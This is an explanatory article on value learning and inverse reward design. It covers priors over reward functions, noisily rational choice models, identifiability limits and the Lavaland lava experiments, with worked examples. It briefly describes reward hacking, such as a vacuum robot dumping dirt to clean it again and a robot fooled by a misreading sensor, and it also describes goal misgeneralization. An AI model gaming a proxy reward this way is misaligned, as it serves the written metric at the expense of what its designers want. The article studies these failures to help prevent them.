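# When the prior decides: inferring what designers want in situations they never imagined

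## Treating a reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, choose and write, when nobody has given it a complete statement of their goals. Its central idea is that a goal someone gives a machine is evidence of what that person wants, but fallible evidence, because people leave things out. To interpret a goal this way, the machine needs a prior, which is its initial view of which goals people are likely to have. The prior soon stops mattering in familiar situations, where evidence accumulates, but it may determine what the machine does in situations that nobody foresaw.

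Researchers usually describe the machine as an agent in an environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the action leads with some probability to a new state. A run of states and actions makes a path. A reward function assigns a number to each path, and the agent plans by searching for actions that lead to a high number. (The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process.) A common simplification builds the number out of features, which are measured properties of a state or path, such as how many steps the agent took. The designer gives each feature a weight, positive for things she wants and negative for things she does not, and the reward is the weighted sum:

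reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The designer can choose the features or the weights badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote down. The true reward scores outcomes the way the designer would want, and here it would presumably give credit for a clean floor. The agent never observes the true reward. It has only the proxy and whatever else people do that gives evidence of what they want.

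### Updating on a single choice

Suppose the same robot is returning to its charging dock with muddy wheels, and a pale rug lies in the way. The setting is based on *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which illustrates reward learning with a small grid, a rug and a goal. Reaching the dock adds 10 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. Only the penalty for crossing the rug is uncertain. It is 2 per square under one candidate reward, "careful", and zero under the other, "indifferent".

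| Candidate reward | Across the rug (4 steps, 2 squares of rug) | Round the rug (6 steps, no rug) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Indifferent | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The prior is the set of probabilities the candidates have before any evidence, here 50 per cent each. The owner then takes the remote control and steers the robot round the rug. The likelihood is how probable that choice would be if a given candidate were the true reward, say 0.88 under "careful" and 0.12 under "indifferent". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence, which is 88 per cent for "careful".

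The answer depends on the prior. If "careful" starts at 10 per cent, the products are 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.088 and 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, and the posterior for "careful" is only about 45 per cent. It rises to 86 per cent if the owner goes round the rug a second time, and to 98 per cent after a third. Two people who start with very different priors usually end up close together, as long as they keep getting evidence that bears on their disagreement.

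Second, a choice carries information only about features on which the options differ. Both routes end at the dock, so however often the owner steers past the rug, her choices don't reveal how much she values the dock. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about a similar comparison in their grid.

### Modelling a fallible person

The figures 0.88 and 0.12 come from the usual model of human choice. If people always took the best option, one choice would rule out "indifferent" altogether. Real people slip and get distracted, so the model makes better options exponentially more probable without making worse ones impossible:

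P(choice c, if the reward is r) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′

Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents this as the standard model. The parameter β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The example used β = 1. The owner's single choice would have moved a 50 per cent prior to 55 per cent with β = 0.1, and to 99.8 per cent with β = 3.

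Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with that knowledge, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond it. A wider margin gives a lower β.

The value of β is harder to defend. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers can infer it from choices only if they have a known reward to calibrate against. β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In practice, someone usually fixes a number. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, through experiments and proofs, that overestimating β does particular harm to the inference. If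 β is too high, one accidental press on the remote control counts as near-proof of what the owner wants. The likelihood therefore depends on a designer's guess, as the prior does.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same model to many human acts besides steering, treating each as a choice from a set of options that is often unstated. Someone who hits the off switch could have let the robot carry on, so the act is evidence that what the robot was going to do had a low reward. Writing a reward function is also a choice, made from all the functions the designer could have written, each of which stands for the behaviour it would produce. Jeon and colleagues concede that the researcher often has to guess the set of options, and that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

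### Acting on a posterior

Once the agent has a posterior over reward functions, it needs a rule for choosing actions. It can plan for the average by choosing the action with the highest expected reward, weighting each candidate reward function by its posterior probability. Or it can plan for the worst case by finding each action's lowest reward across the candidates still under consideration, then choosing the action for which that reward is highest.

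The two rules can disagree. The sceptical prior and one observation gave a posterior of 45 per cent on "careful". Crossing the rug then has an expected reward of about 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 6 = 4.2, against 4 for going round, so the average planner crosses. The worst-case planner goes round, because crossing could earn as little as 2 while going round earns at least 4. Changing only the prior, to an even one, would reduce the expected reward of crossing to about 2.5, and the average planner would go round too.

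### How the idea developed

This approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in 2000 as the task of working out, from an actor's behaviour, which reward function the actor is optimising. In general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so researchers have needed something besides the data to choose among them. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb that favours a reward under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir, in 2007, put an explicit prior on rewards. Ziebart and colleagues, in 2008, did so indirectly, by assuming that all paths were equally probable beforehand.

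Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, brought the question into research on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that writing out human values by hand is difficult if not impossible. He compared the task to recognising cats in video, where programmers also cannot write down the rule but can train a system on labelled examples. He worried that a training set might contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, because nobody had thought to include them. The simplest rule that fits such data might rate the dolls highly.

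Soares left open how a system could identify the dimensions along which its data carry little information. Even a system that could list them might ask about them in a useless order. He imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether the people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest. The most important question is obvious to a person, but only because the person knows things that the training set does not contain.

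In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. In one of their examples, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. Once the teaching is over, the robot does best by acting on its mean estimate of θ, making only paperclips if that mean is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. The definition of the game also includes a prior over θ that both players know, but it leaves open how to get such a prior for real human wishes.

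A year later, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the reasoning to the written reward itself. Inverse reward design means inferring the true reward from the proxy the designer wrote and the environment they wrote it for. In the paper's example, the designer has grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later meets lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free training environment, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty whether the designer minds lava. The paper combines this inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to unfavourable candidate rewards. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) joined the two lines of work into one argument for systems that respond to uncertainty about the goals of the people they serve.

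### What current systems do instead

Developers of today's leading AI systems train a language model on a very large body of text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. These systems do not compute posteriors over reward functions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward: human feedback, automatic checks such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known one, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model scores responses against. Developers mix these kinds. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for code and logic alongside a reward model, a network that its developers trained on pairwise preferences between responses. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference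 data from reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus.

Learned reward models are usually trained with a likelihood but no explicit prior. Training on pairs of responses applies the noisily rational formula to the two options and searches for a single reward function that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Many functions fit the same preferences about equally well, and training ends with one of them. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, observe that any neural network tends to favour some configurations over others, which loosely corresponds to a prior. They also warn against relying too heavily on this comparison, since networks don't perform perfect Bayesian updates.

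*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them. A program gives the same output the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the system in training can find. But a check is still a proxy for what the designer wants. Software tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and software that passes them all can behave badly in others.

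People can give evidence of what they want only about situations they have encountered or imagined. In a situation unlike any of those, candidate rewards that fit all the evidence equally well may favor opposite actions. The agent's choice then depends on the prior, whether a designer wrote it down or it is implicit in a trained network. Nobody has checked that choice in advance, and it may arise where a mistake would do the most harm.

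## What it means for the prior to decide

A judgement is prior-dominated if different priors that informed people could defend would lead the agent to different judgements, even after it has taken all the available evidence into account. The judgement may be a probability, but a choice of action is usually what matters.

Without the restriction to defensible priors, the definition would cover every case. An agent that starts out certain that the owner doesn't mind tracks on her rug will stay certain whatever she does, because it gives zero probability to her minding, and under Bayes' rule zero times any likelihood is still zero. People can reasonably disagree about how wide the defensible range is, and so about whether the prior decides a particular case.

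Sometimes the prior decides only because there is too little data. After the owner steers the robot round her rug once, the even and sceptical priors still lead to different choices. After a second trip they lead to the same choice, because crossing is then worth only about 2.6 to the sceptical agent, against 4 for going round.

In other cases the judgement depends on an unidentified quantity, one that no amount of evidence of the available kind bears on directly. For example, the owner could steer past her rug a thousand times without revealing what she thinks of wet cement.

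### A shortcut over unfamiliar ground

Suppose a robot has to reach a target worth 10. It can take a detour that costs 4, which leaves 6, or a free shortcut across a kind of terrain that was absent from its training. With probability p, the designer would consider crossing this terrain a disaster worth −100. Otherwise the terrain counts for nothing. The expected reward of crossing is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (10 − 100) = 10 − 100p

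An agent that plans for the average therefore crosses if p is below 0.04.

| Prior probability p of a disaster | Expected reward of crossing | Reward of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 6 | Cross |
| 0.03 | 7 | 6 | Cross |
| 0.05 | 5 | 6 | Detour |
| 0.10 | 0 | 6 | Detour |

It is hard to argue that 0.03 is reasonable and 0.05 is not, yet the robot does opposite things under them. The lava in *Inverse Reward Design* has the same role as the terrain here.

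The threshold is the loss from taking the detour divided by the possible loss from crossing. If the possible loss from crossing were 10,000, the robot should cross only if p was below 0.0004, and few people could defend a probability that precisely. If instead the loss from the detour were only 0.5, the threshold would be 0.005, and the robot should take the detour under every prior in the table. The choice would then no longer be prior-dominated, even though the evidence would still have no bearing on the terrain.

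### Why training data cannot move the probability

Write t for the weight of the terrain and w for all the other weights, such as those on steps and rugs. The reward of a route c is

r(c) = (reward from the other features, using w) + t × (amount of terrain on c)

No route available in training crosses the terrain, so t is multiplied by zero wherever it appears in the noisily rational formula, and the probability of the designer's choices is the same for every value of t. If all the options cross an equal amount of terrain, t still has no effect, because the factor containing it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The likelihood of all the training data, D, is therefore P(D | w), which doesn't depend on t.

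Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior, where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(w, t | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w) × P(t | w)

To get the posterior for t at a given w, divide by the total over all values of t. The first two factors don't depend on t, so they cancel:

P(t | w, D) = P(t | w)

Given the other weights, the terrain's weight has exactly the same distribution after training as before, no matter how many observations there are.

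The overall probability of t can still change, because it is an average over the possible values of w, and training changes how probable those are:

P(t | D) = sum over w of P(t | w) × P(w | D)

If t and w are independent under the prior, the average is the same as before. Suppose instead that the designer's prior links the terrain to the rug. She thinks that people who worry about rugs also worry about other surfaces, so she puts the chance of a disaster at 6 per cent if the owner is careful and 1 per cent if the owner is indifferent. If both kinds of owner are equally likely at first, p is 0.035 and the robot would cross. After the owner steers round the rug once, the probability that the owner is careful rises to 88 per cent, p rises to about 0.054, and the robot takes the detour.

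The robot seems to have learned something about the terrain, but the designer supplied the link. Another designer might reason that a careful owner would have fenced off anything dangerous, so terrain she left open is probably harmless. He would swap the two figures, and the same observation would lower p from 0.035 to 0.016. No further trips round the rug could show which designer was right.

### A long-running dispute in statistics

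Statisticians have met this problem in many other settings and have disagreed about its importance. San Martín and González (2010) cite a famous remark from Lindley (1971) that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is correct about calculation, since Bayes' rule produces a posterior for the terrain as readily as for the rug. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to one. But he warns that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the prior and posterior distributions are identical.

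Someone who saw only a posterior of this kind might mistake it for something learned from the data. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a parameter between 0 and 1 whose prior is a smooth hump centred on one half. If the data carry no information about the parameter, the posterior is the same hump.

A designer who tries to avoid choosing a prior by treating every possible weight, however large, as equally likely ends up with an improper prior, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. Data often fix this by concentrating the posterior on a limited range, but they can't do so for an unidentified weight, and Poirier notes that the posterior may then be improper too. In the shortcut example, the expected reward of crossing would have no definite value.

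In a middle case, called partial identification, the evidence narrows a quantity to a range but no further. Suppose the designer makes no errors and once sent the robot across the terrain to avoid a detour with a penalty of 20. The terrain's penalty is then at most 20. If the detour's penalty is now 4, the robot should cross when it expects the terrain's penalty to be below 4, and the prior determines where between 0 and 20 that expectation falls.

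*Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that when data only set limits of this sort, the posterior shrinks towards zero exponentially fast outside the permitted region as data accumulate, but stays above some positive level inside it. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that in large samples, the smallest set that holds a given share of the posterior probability leaves out parts of the estimated permitted region. A robot might therefore report with 90 per cent confidence that the penalty lies between 0 and 8, even though the data fit a penalty of 15 just as well. Frequentist confidence sets, which use no prior, extend beyond the edges of the region.

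### Which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart

The terrain is unidentified because the example keeps it out of training. But even an observer who sees all of an agent's behaviour can't fully determine its reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much of the reward remains undetermined. They consider an agent that earns a bonus for making unpredictable choices, so it chooses much like the noisily rational person. They also assume that the observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state.

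Take an environment with 100 states and 4 actions in each. A reward function that depends on the state and the action consists of 400 numbers. The action probabilities in each state have to add up to one, so they provide only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. One number per state is missing, and Cao and colleagues show that it corresponds to the state's value, meaning the total reward the agent expects from there onwards. An observer can pick any values v at all, and exactly one reward function will combine them with the observed behaviour:

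reward(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and λ is the size of the bonus for unpredictability. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. The observer can't separate an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it may lead to. For example, a person who walks to the kitchen may enjoy the walk or may want to be in the kitchen.

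In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended the question to other kinds of evidence. They call a reward partially identifiable if even unlimited evidence would fit several reward functions. Whether this is a problem depends on what the reward is used for. If the same behaviour is optimal under all the compatible rewards, the agent can pick any of them.

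A well-known harmless difference is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ to every state, charges the agent Φ when it leaves a state and pays it when it arrives in one:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Along any path, each bonus cancels out with the penalty at the next step, leaving only the penalty for the starting state. The agent can't affect that penalty, so its best course of action stays the same.

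Comparisons between paths, which developers use to train most reward models, can determine more of the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if noisily rational people compared every possible fragment of a path with every other, without limit, their choices would determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. If people compared only complete paths from the usual starting points, some potential shaping would remain undetermined, and the reward of any step the agent cannot reach could be any number. Even ideal feedback therefore leaves the reward undetermined on terrain the agent cannot reach in training.

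The proof also depends on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way. How often they choose the worse path shows how much worse it is. If they never erred, their choices would show only how the paths rank, which isn't enough to weigh a small chance of disaster against a certain detour.

### When a harmless difference begins to matter

In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) shows that the ambiguity in a demonstrator's behaviour does no harm if the demonstrator really was noisily rational and the environment hasn't changed since the agent learned. Under those conditions, all the rewards compatible with the behaviour rank the agent's possible courses of action identically.

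Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the new environment lets the agent reach very different states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. They also show that problems can arise without any new states. For example, a step forward on a slippery floor might take a robot to square A or square B with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 0 for both squares, and another gives +100 for A and −100 for B. The average is zero under both, so no behaviour on the slippery floor could distinguish them. When the floor dries and the step always ends on B, the step is worth 0 under the first reward and −100 under the second.

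Skalse proves that any change in how actions lead to states, however slight, can cause such a disagreement, and that a change in the discount factor can have a similar effect. Whatever the true reward is, some pairs of rewards that fit the evidence end up about as far apart as his measure of distance allows.

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases can be strange. If the odds on the slippery floor moved only from 50–50 to 51–49, an error of 100 would require rewards of about +5,000 and −5,000 that happened to cancel in training. Most people would consider such rewards very unlikely, and an agent whose prior gave them a low probability could expect its learned reward to carry over reasonably well. But that expectation would come from the prior, since the strange rewards fit the training data perfectly. The slippery-floor problem also disappears if the reward depends only on the state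 and the action, not on where the action leads.

Skalse considers learning algorithms with every possible inductive bias and finds that none restores the guarantee. If two possible rewards produce the same data but require different actions, an algorithm that picks one will be wrong whenever the other is true. A good prior can still make errors rare, which is weaker than a guarantee but may be enough.

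More varied evidence helps. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reveals the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea for two or three experts. But the method assumes that someone acts in every state. In a proof about tasks of limited length, Cao and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the reward of an unreachable state, because there are no actions in it to observe. Watching experts in many environments therefore tells the robot about the terrain only if at least one environment contains it.

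### Other ways to get the goal wrong

Prior-dominated judgements overlap with several better-known failures, including misspecification, in which no candidate reward, or no assumed model of the designer, is close to the truth. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes a learner that interprets its data by one rule when a different rule produced them. Suppose the left and right buttons on the remote control are swapped, so that an owner who is happy for the robot to cross her rug keeps sending it round by mistake. Each trip makes the robot more confident that she is careful, so more data make the error worse. In the shortcut example, more data would make no difference, even if the robot's model of the designer were perfect.

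Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour the designer would not want, as when the vacuum robot dumps out dirt and cleans it up again. The robot chooses its actions using the proxy alone, so no prior over rewards affects its decision.

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later. A robot that trained in homes with one rug and now works in a home with ten faces a shift, but its evidence about rugs still applies. A shift creates a prior-dominated judgement only when the right judgement in the new situation depends on something the evidence left open.

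The closest related concept is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. If the charging dock was always in the kitchen during training, the robot may have learned to go to the kitchen, and it will keep going there after the owner moves the dock to the hall. This can happen even if the training reward was correct. Both goals fitted the training equally well, and the learning process settled on one of them, so something like a prior was at work. But unlike goal misgeneralization, which is by definition a failure, a prior-dominated judgement may well be correct. If 3 per cent is an accurate estimate of the chance of disaster on this kind of terrain, a robot that crosses it will avoid disaster 97 times in 100.

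### Two tests

The more direct test is to vary the prior and see whether the action changes. The designer chooses several defensible priors, updates each on the same evidence, and works out what the agent would do under each. In the shortcut example, the robot crosses at 0.03 and takes the detour at 0.05, so the choice is prior-dominated. After one trip round the rug, the even and sceptical priors also lead to different actions. The test can therefore show that a choice is prior-dominated, but not whether more data would change that. It can also miss a prior-dominated choice if the range of priors is too narrow. A designer who tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would wrongly conclude that the prior didn't matter.

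The other test compares the prior and posterior for the quantity that determines the action, which is p in the shortcut example. The designer should check p separately, because training may have settled dozens of other weights and made the posterior as a whole look well informed. If p is the same before and after training, the evidence probably had no bearing on it.

This comparison can mislead in both directions. When the designer linked the terrain to the rug, p rose from 0.035 to 0.054 without any direct evidence about terrain. To catch this, she should compare the probabilities with the other weights held fixed. The chance of a disaster given a careful owner was 6 per cent both before and after the observation. Relevant evidence can also cancel out. If the owner steers round the rug once and across it once, the probability of "careful" returns to 50 per cent, although both choices were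 evidence about whether the owner is careful. She can check for this by asking whether any observation of the available kind would be more probable under one value of the quantity than under another.

Together, the two tests suggest whether the agent should wait or seek a different kind of evidence. If the action changes with the prior, and further observations would directly change the quantity that decides the action, the agent should wait for more of them when the delay is acceptable. If no further observations would do this, waiting won't help, and the agent needs other evidence, such as the designer's answer to a question about the terrain. Neither test will reveal a hazard that is missing from all the candidate rewards, because there is then no probability to vary or compare.

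## Inverse reward design, step by step

Both tests need a posterior, so we have to specify how likely the designer would be to write the reward they did if a given candidate were the true reward. Inverse reward design (IRD) supplies a formula for this. In the lava example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer, an engineer named Alice, wants a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests Rob on a map of grass and dirt, and it encounters lava only later.

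### From a wish to a reward, and back

Alice's task is the reward design problem, which Singh and colleagues had already formalised. It has four parts: the true reward, which only she knows; the training environment; the set of proxy rewards she could write down; and an agent model, which predicts how Rob would behave under each proxy. She has to pick a proxy whose predicted behaviour scores well under the true reward. *RDA* (2026) extends the problem to designers who give an instruction, for example in text or video, and leave an automated system to find the reward function.

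According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Singh's team observed that even a perfect designer might write a proxy that differs from the true reward, because a robot with limited abilities may do better with such a proxy. For example, a robot that can plan only a few moves ahead might need some reward for getting closer to the target, although getting closer is worth nothing in itself. In IRD, by contrast, Alice's proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes and forgets things.

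Rob has to infer the true reward from the proxy, the training environment, the set of proxies Alice could have written and the agent model. It can do this by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to better behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the true reward. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, justify this assumption by noting that designers write a reward, check what the robot does in training, adjust the reward and try again.

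In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that makes robots to tidy living rooms. The company fills a warehouse with mock homes, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. The engineers have then checked how the robots behave in the warehouse, but they may never have thought about a weight in the reward that made no difference to that behaviour.

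### The likelihood and the posterior

Write w for a candidate list of true weights and u for the weights in the proxy. The calculation starts with Rob's behaviour under the proxy. The agent model is the noisily rational formula again, so on the training map Rob takes each path with a probability that rises exponentially with its proxy reward. Averaging the features over those paths gives F(u), which might record that Rob takes 6.2 steps and crosses 0.1 squares of grass. The true value of this behaviour is w · F(u), where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The likelihood is

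P(u | w, M) = exp(β × w · F(u)) / Z(w)

Here M is the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, just as it measured how reliably the owner used the remote control. The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to one:

Z(w) = sum of exp(β × w · F(u′)) over every proxy u′ she could have written

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, where P(w) is the prior:

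P(w | u, M) ∝ P(u | w, M) × P(w)

Suppose Alice's map offers two routes to a target worth 10. One is a dirt path of 6 steps and the other a shortcut of 4 steps, 2 of them on grass. Each step costs 1. To keep the example small, suppose she can write only two proxies and Rob follows either without error. One proxy penalises grass and sends Rob along the dirt, while the other ignores grass and sends it down the shortcut. Alice writes the proxy that penalises grass. Her true weight on grass is either −2 or 0, with equal prior probability. Her true weight on lava is −100 with a prior probability of 3 per cent, and otherwise 0. With β = 1, the results are:

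| True weights | Value of dirt path | Value of shortcut | Likelihood of Alice's proxy | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −2, lava −100 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Grass −2, lava 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 48.5% | 85.4% |
| Grass 0, lava −100 | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 48.5% | 11.6% |

Rob could not have learned anything from the numerator of the likelihood alone. The dirt path is worth 4 whether or not Alice minds about grass, so the numerator is exp(4), about 55, in every row. The denominator, Z, accounts for what she could have written instead. It is about 62 if she minds about grass, because the shortcut would have been worse, and about 458 if she doesn't, because the shortcut would have been better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually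 concludes that the others are not, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

### Why the lava weight stays where it was

Alice's proxy raised the probability that she minds about grass from 50 to 88 per cent. The probability that lava is a disaster stayed at 3 per cent, which is the sum of the two rows with lava at −100.

As with the unfamiliar terrain, if a training map has no lava, Rob crosses none under any proxy, so the lava weight drops out of w · F(u) and of every term in Z(w). Raising β doesn't change this, so even a robot that trusts its designer completely learns nothing directly about lava from her.

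The number Alice wrote for lava has no effect either. Suppose she thought of lava at the last minute and added a penalty of 50, but left her map as it was. Rob would behave the same on the map as before, so its posterior would not change and her warning would be lost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that Rob should treat rewards that produce similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever of them the designer wrote. This makes sense only when the designer did not choose the number deliberately.

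When Filan asked how designers might respond to a robot that reasons this way, Hadfield-Menell said that a designer who notices such a gap should add the missing terrain to the development environment. He also conceded that the model leaves out a potentially large source of evidence, because designers tend to choose test environments that convey what they think is important.

### Approximating the normalising constant

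With two proxies, Z(w) has two terms. Real weights can take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, and Rob has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behavior it would produce. Rob can't ignore Z(w) either, because it differs from one candidate w to the next. Most methods for sampling from a posterior compare candidates with each other, so they can skip a constant only if all the candidates share it. Statisticians call likelihoods of this kind doubly intractable.

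Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The sampling approximation replaces the integral with a manageable number of proxies. Rob draws some lists of weights at random, plans a route through the training environment for each, and records the resulting features as F₁, F₂ and so on. For every candidate w it then adds up

exp(β × w · F(w)) + exp(β × w · F₁) + exp(β × w · F₂) + …

The first term covers the case in which Alice wrote the candidate w itself. (The paper prints this term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.) The researchers found that including the term helped. It probably helps because F(w) is close to the best behaviour available under w. If the random draws missed that behaviour, Z(w) would be too small and w would seem too probable.

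The demonstration approximation leaves out the alternative proxies and compares Rob's behaviour with every path it could take on the training map:

P(w | u, M) ∝ [exp(w · F(u)) / sum of exp(w · φ) over every path]^β × P(w)

Here φ stands for the features of a path. The expression in square brackets is the likelihood that a noisily rational person with true weights w would give one demonstration with features F(u). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. Rob therefore works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the grass example, one proxy from a designer with β = 3 raises the probability that Alice minds about grass from 50 to 99.8 per cent, and so do three demonstrations with β = 1.

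Both approximations use only paths through the training environment, so the lava weight drops out of them, as it does from the exact formula.

### The Lavaland tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. For the two proof-of-concept tests, they picked the proxies uniformly at random. They measured the share of runs in which a robot touched lava, and compared robots that used IRD and planned cautiously against robots that maximised the proxy as written.

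The test of side effects follows Alice's story. The robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. If the proxy doesn't penalise lava, a robot that follows it literally drives through lava whenever that is the quickest way to the target. A robot that uses IRD has a posterior in which the lava weight could be almost anything, and because it plans cautiously, it drives around the lava.

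The test of reward hacking uses two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. In training the sensors always agree. If the true reward gives "target" a weight of a on one sensor and b on the other, reaching the target in training always earns a + b, so the evidence can narrow only the sum. A sum of 10 could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 30 and −20, and the prior determines how probable each split is. At test time, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. A literal robot whose proxy relies on the second sensor may drive to the lava, while the cautious robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

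The robots that used IRD avoided the lava in the side-effects test and went to the deceptive squares less often in the reward-hacking test. This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence about rewards written by people, because no person wrote the proxies. The unfamiliar terrain was also always harmful, and the researchers counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. A designer who had forgotten about lava would also be unlikely to have built a lava feature, so the researchers added a harder test without one.

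### Why the posterior is not enough

Without the cautious planning, a robot can compute the whole IRD posterior and still drive into the lava. The reward is a weighted sum, so the expected reward of a path is the same as its reward under the average weights:

average of (w · φ) = (average of w) · φ

The spread of the posterior doesn't affect this. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the average weight for lava is the prior mean. So if the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, Rob will treat crossing lava as carrying no penalty, whether the standard deviation is 1 or 1,000.

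Hadfield-Menell made the same point to Filan, saying that planning for the average in effect assumes that the states the designer never thought about "are equal to their prior value", and that in practice it isn't very different from following the proxy literally. He didn't think this was irrational, because as far as the robot can tell, the new terrain could equally be a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the gold. Filan objected that the carpet illustrates uncertainty about what the terrain does rather than about what the designer wants. He suggested a better example, in which a robot can cross lava unharmed but comes out too hot for people to touch.

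Hadfield-Menell also admitted that his team had used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior out of laziness, when they should have looked for one that gives more probability to extreme failures. Filan pointed out that symmetric heavier tails would not help, because the added chances of disaster and windfall would cancel out in the average. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra probability would have to be on the bad side only. He thinks risk-averse planning adds the knowledge that surprises can be catastrophic without anyone having to specify such a prior. If he is right, caution partly substitutes for prior knowledge that the designers had but didn't write down.

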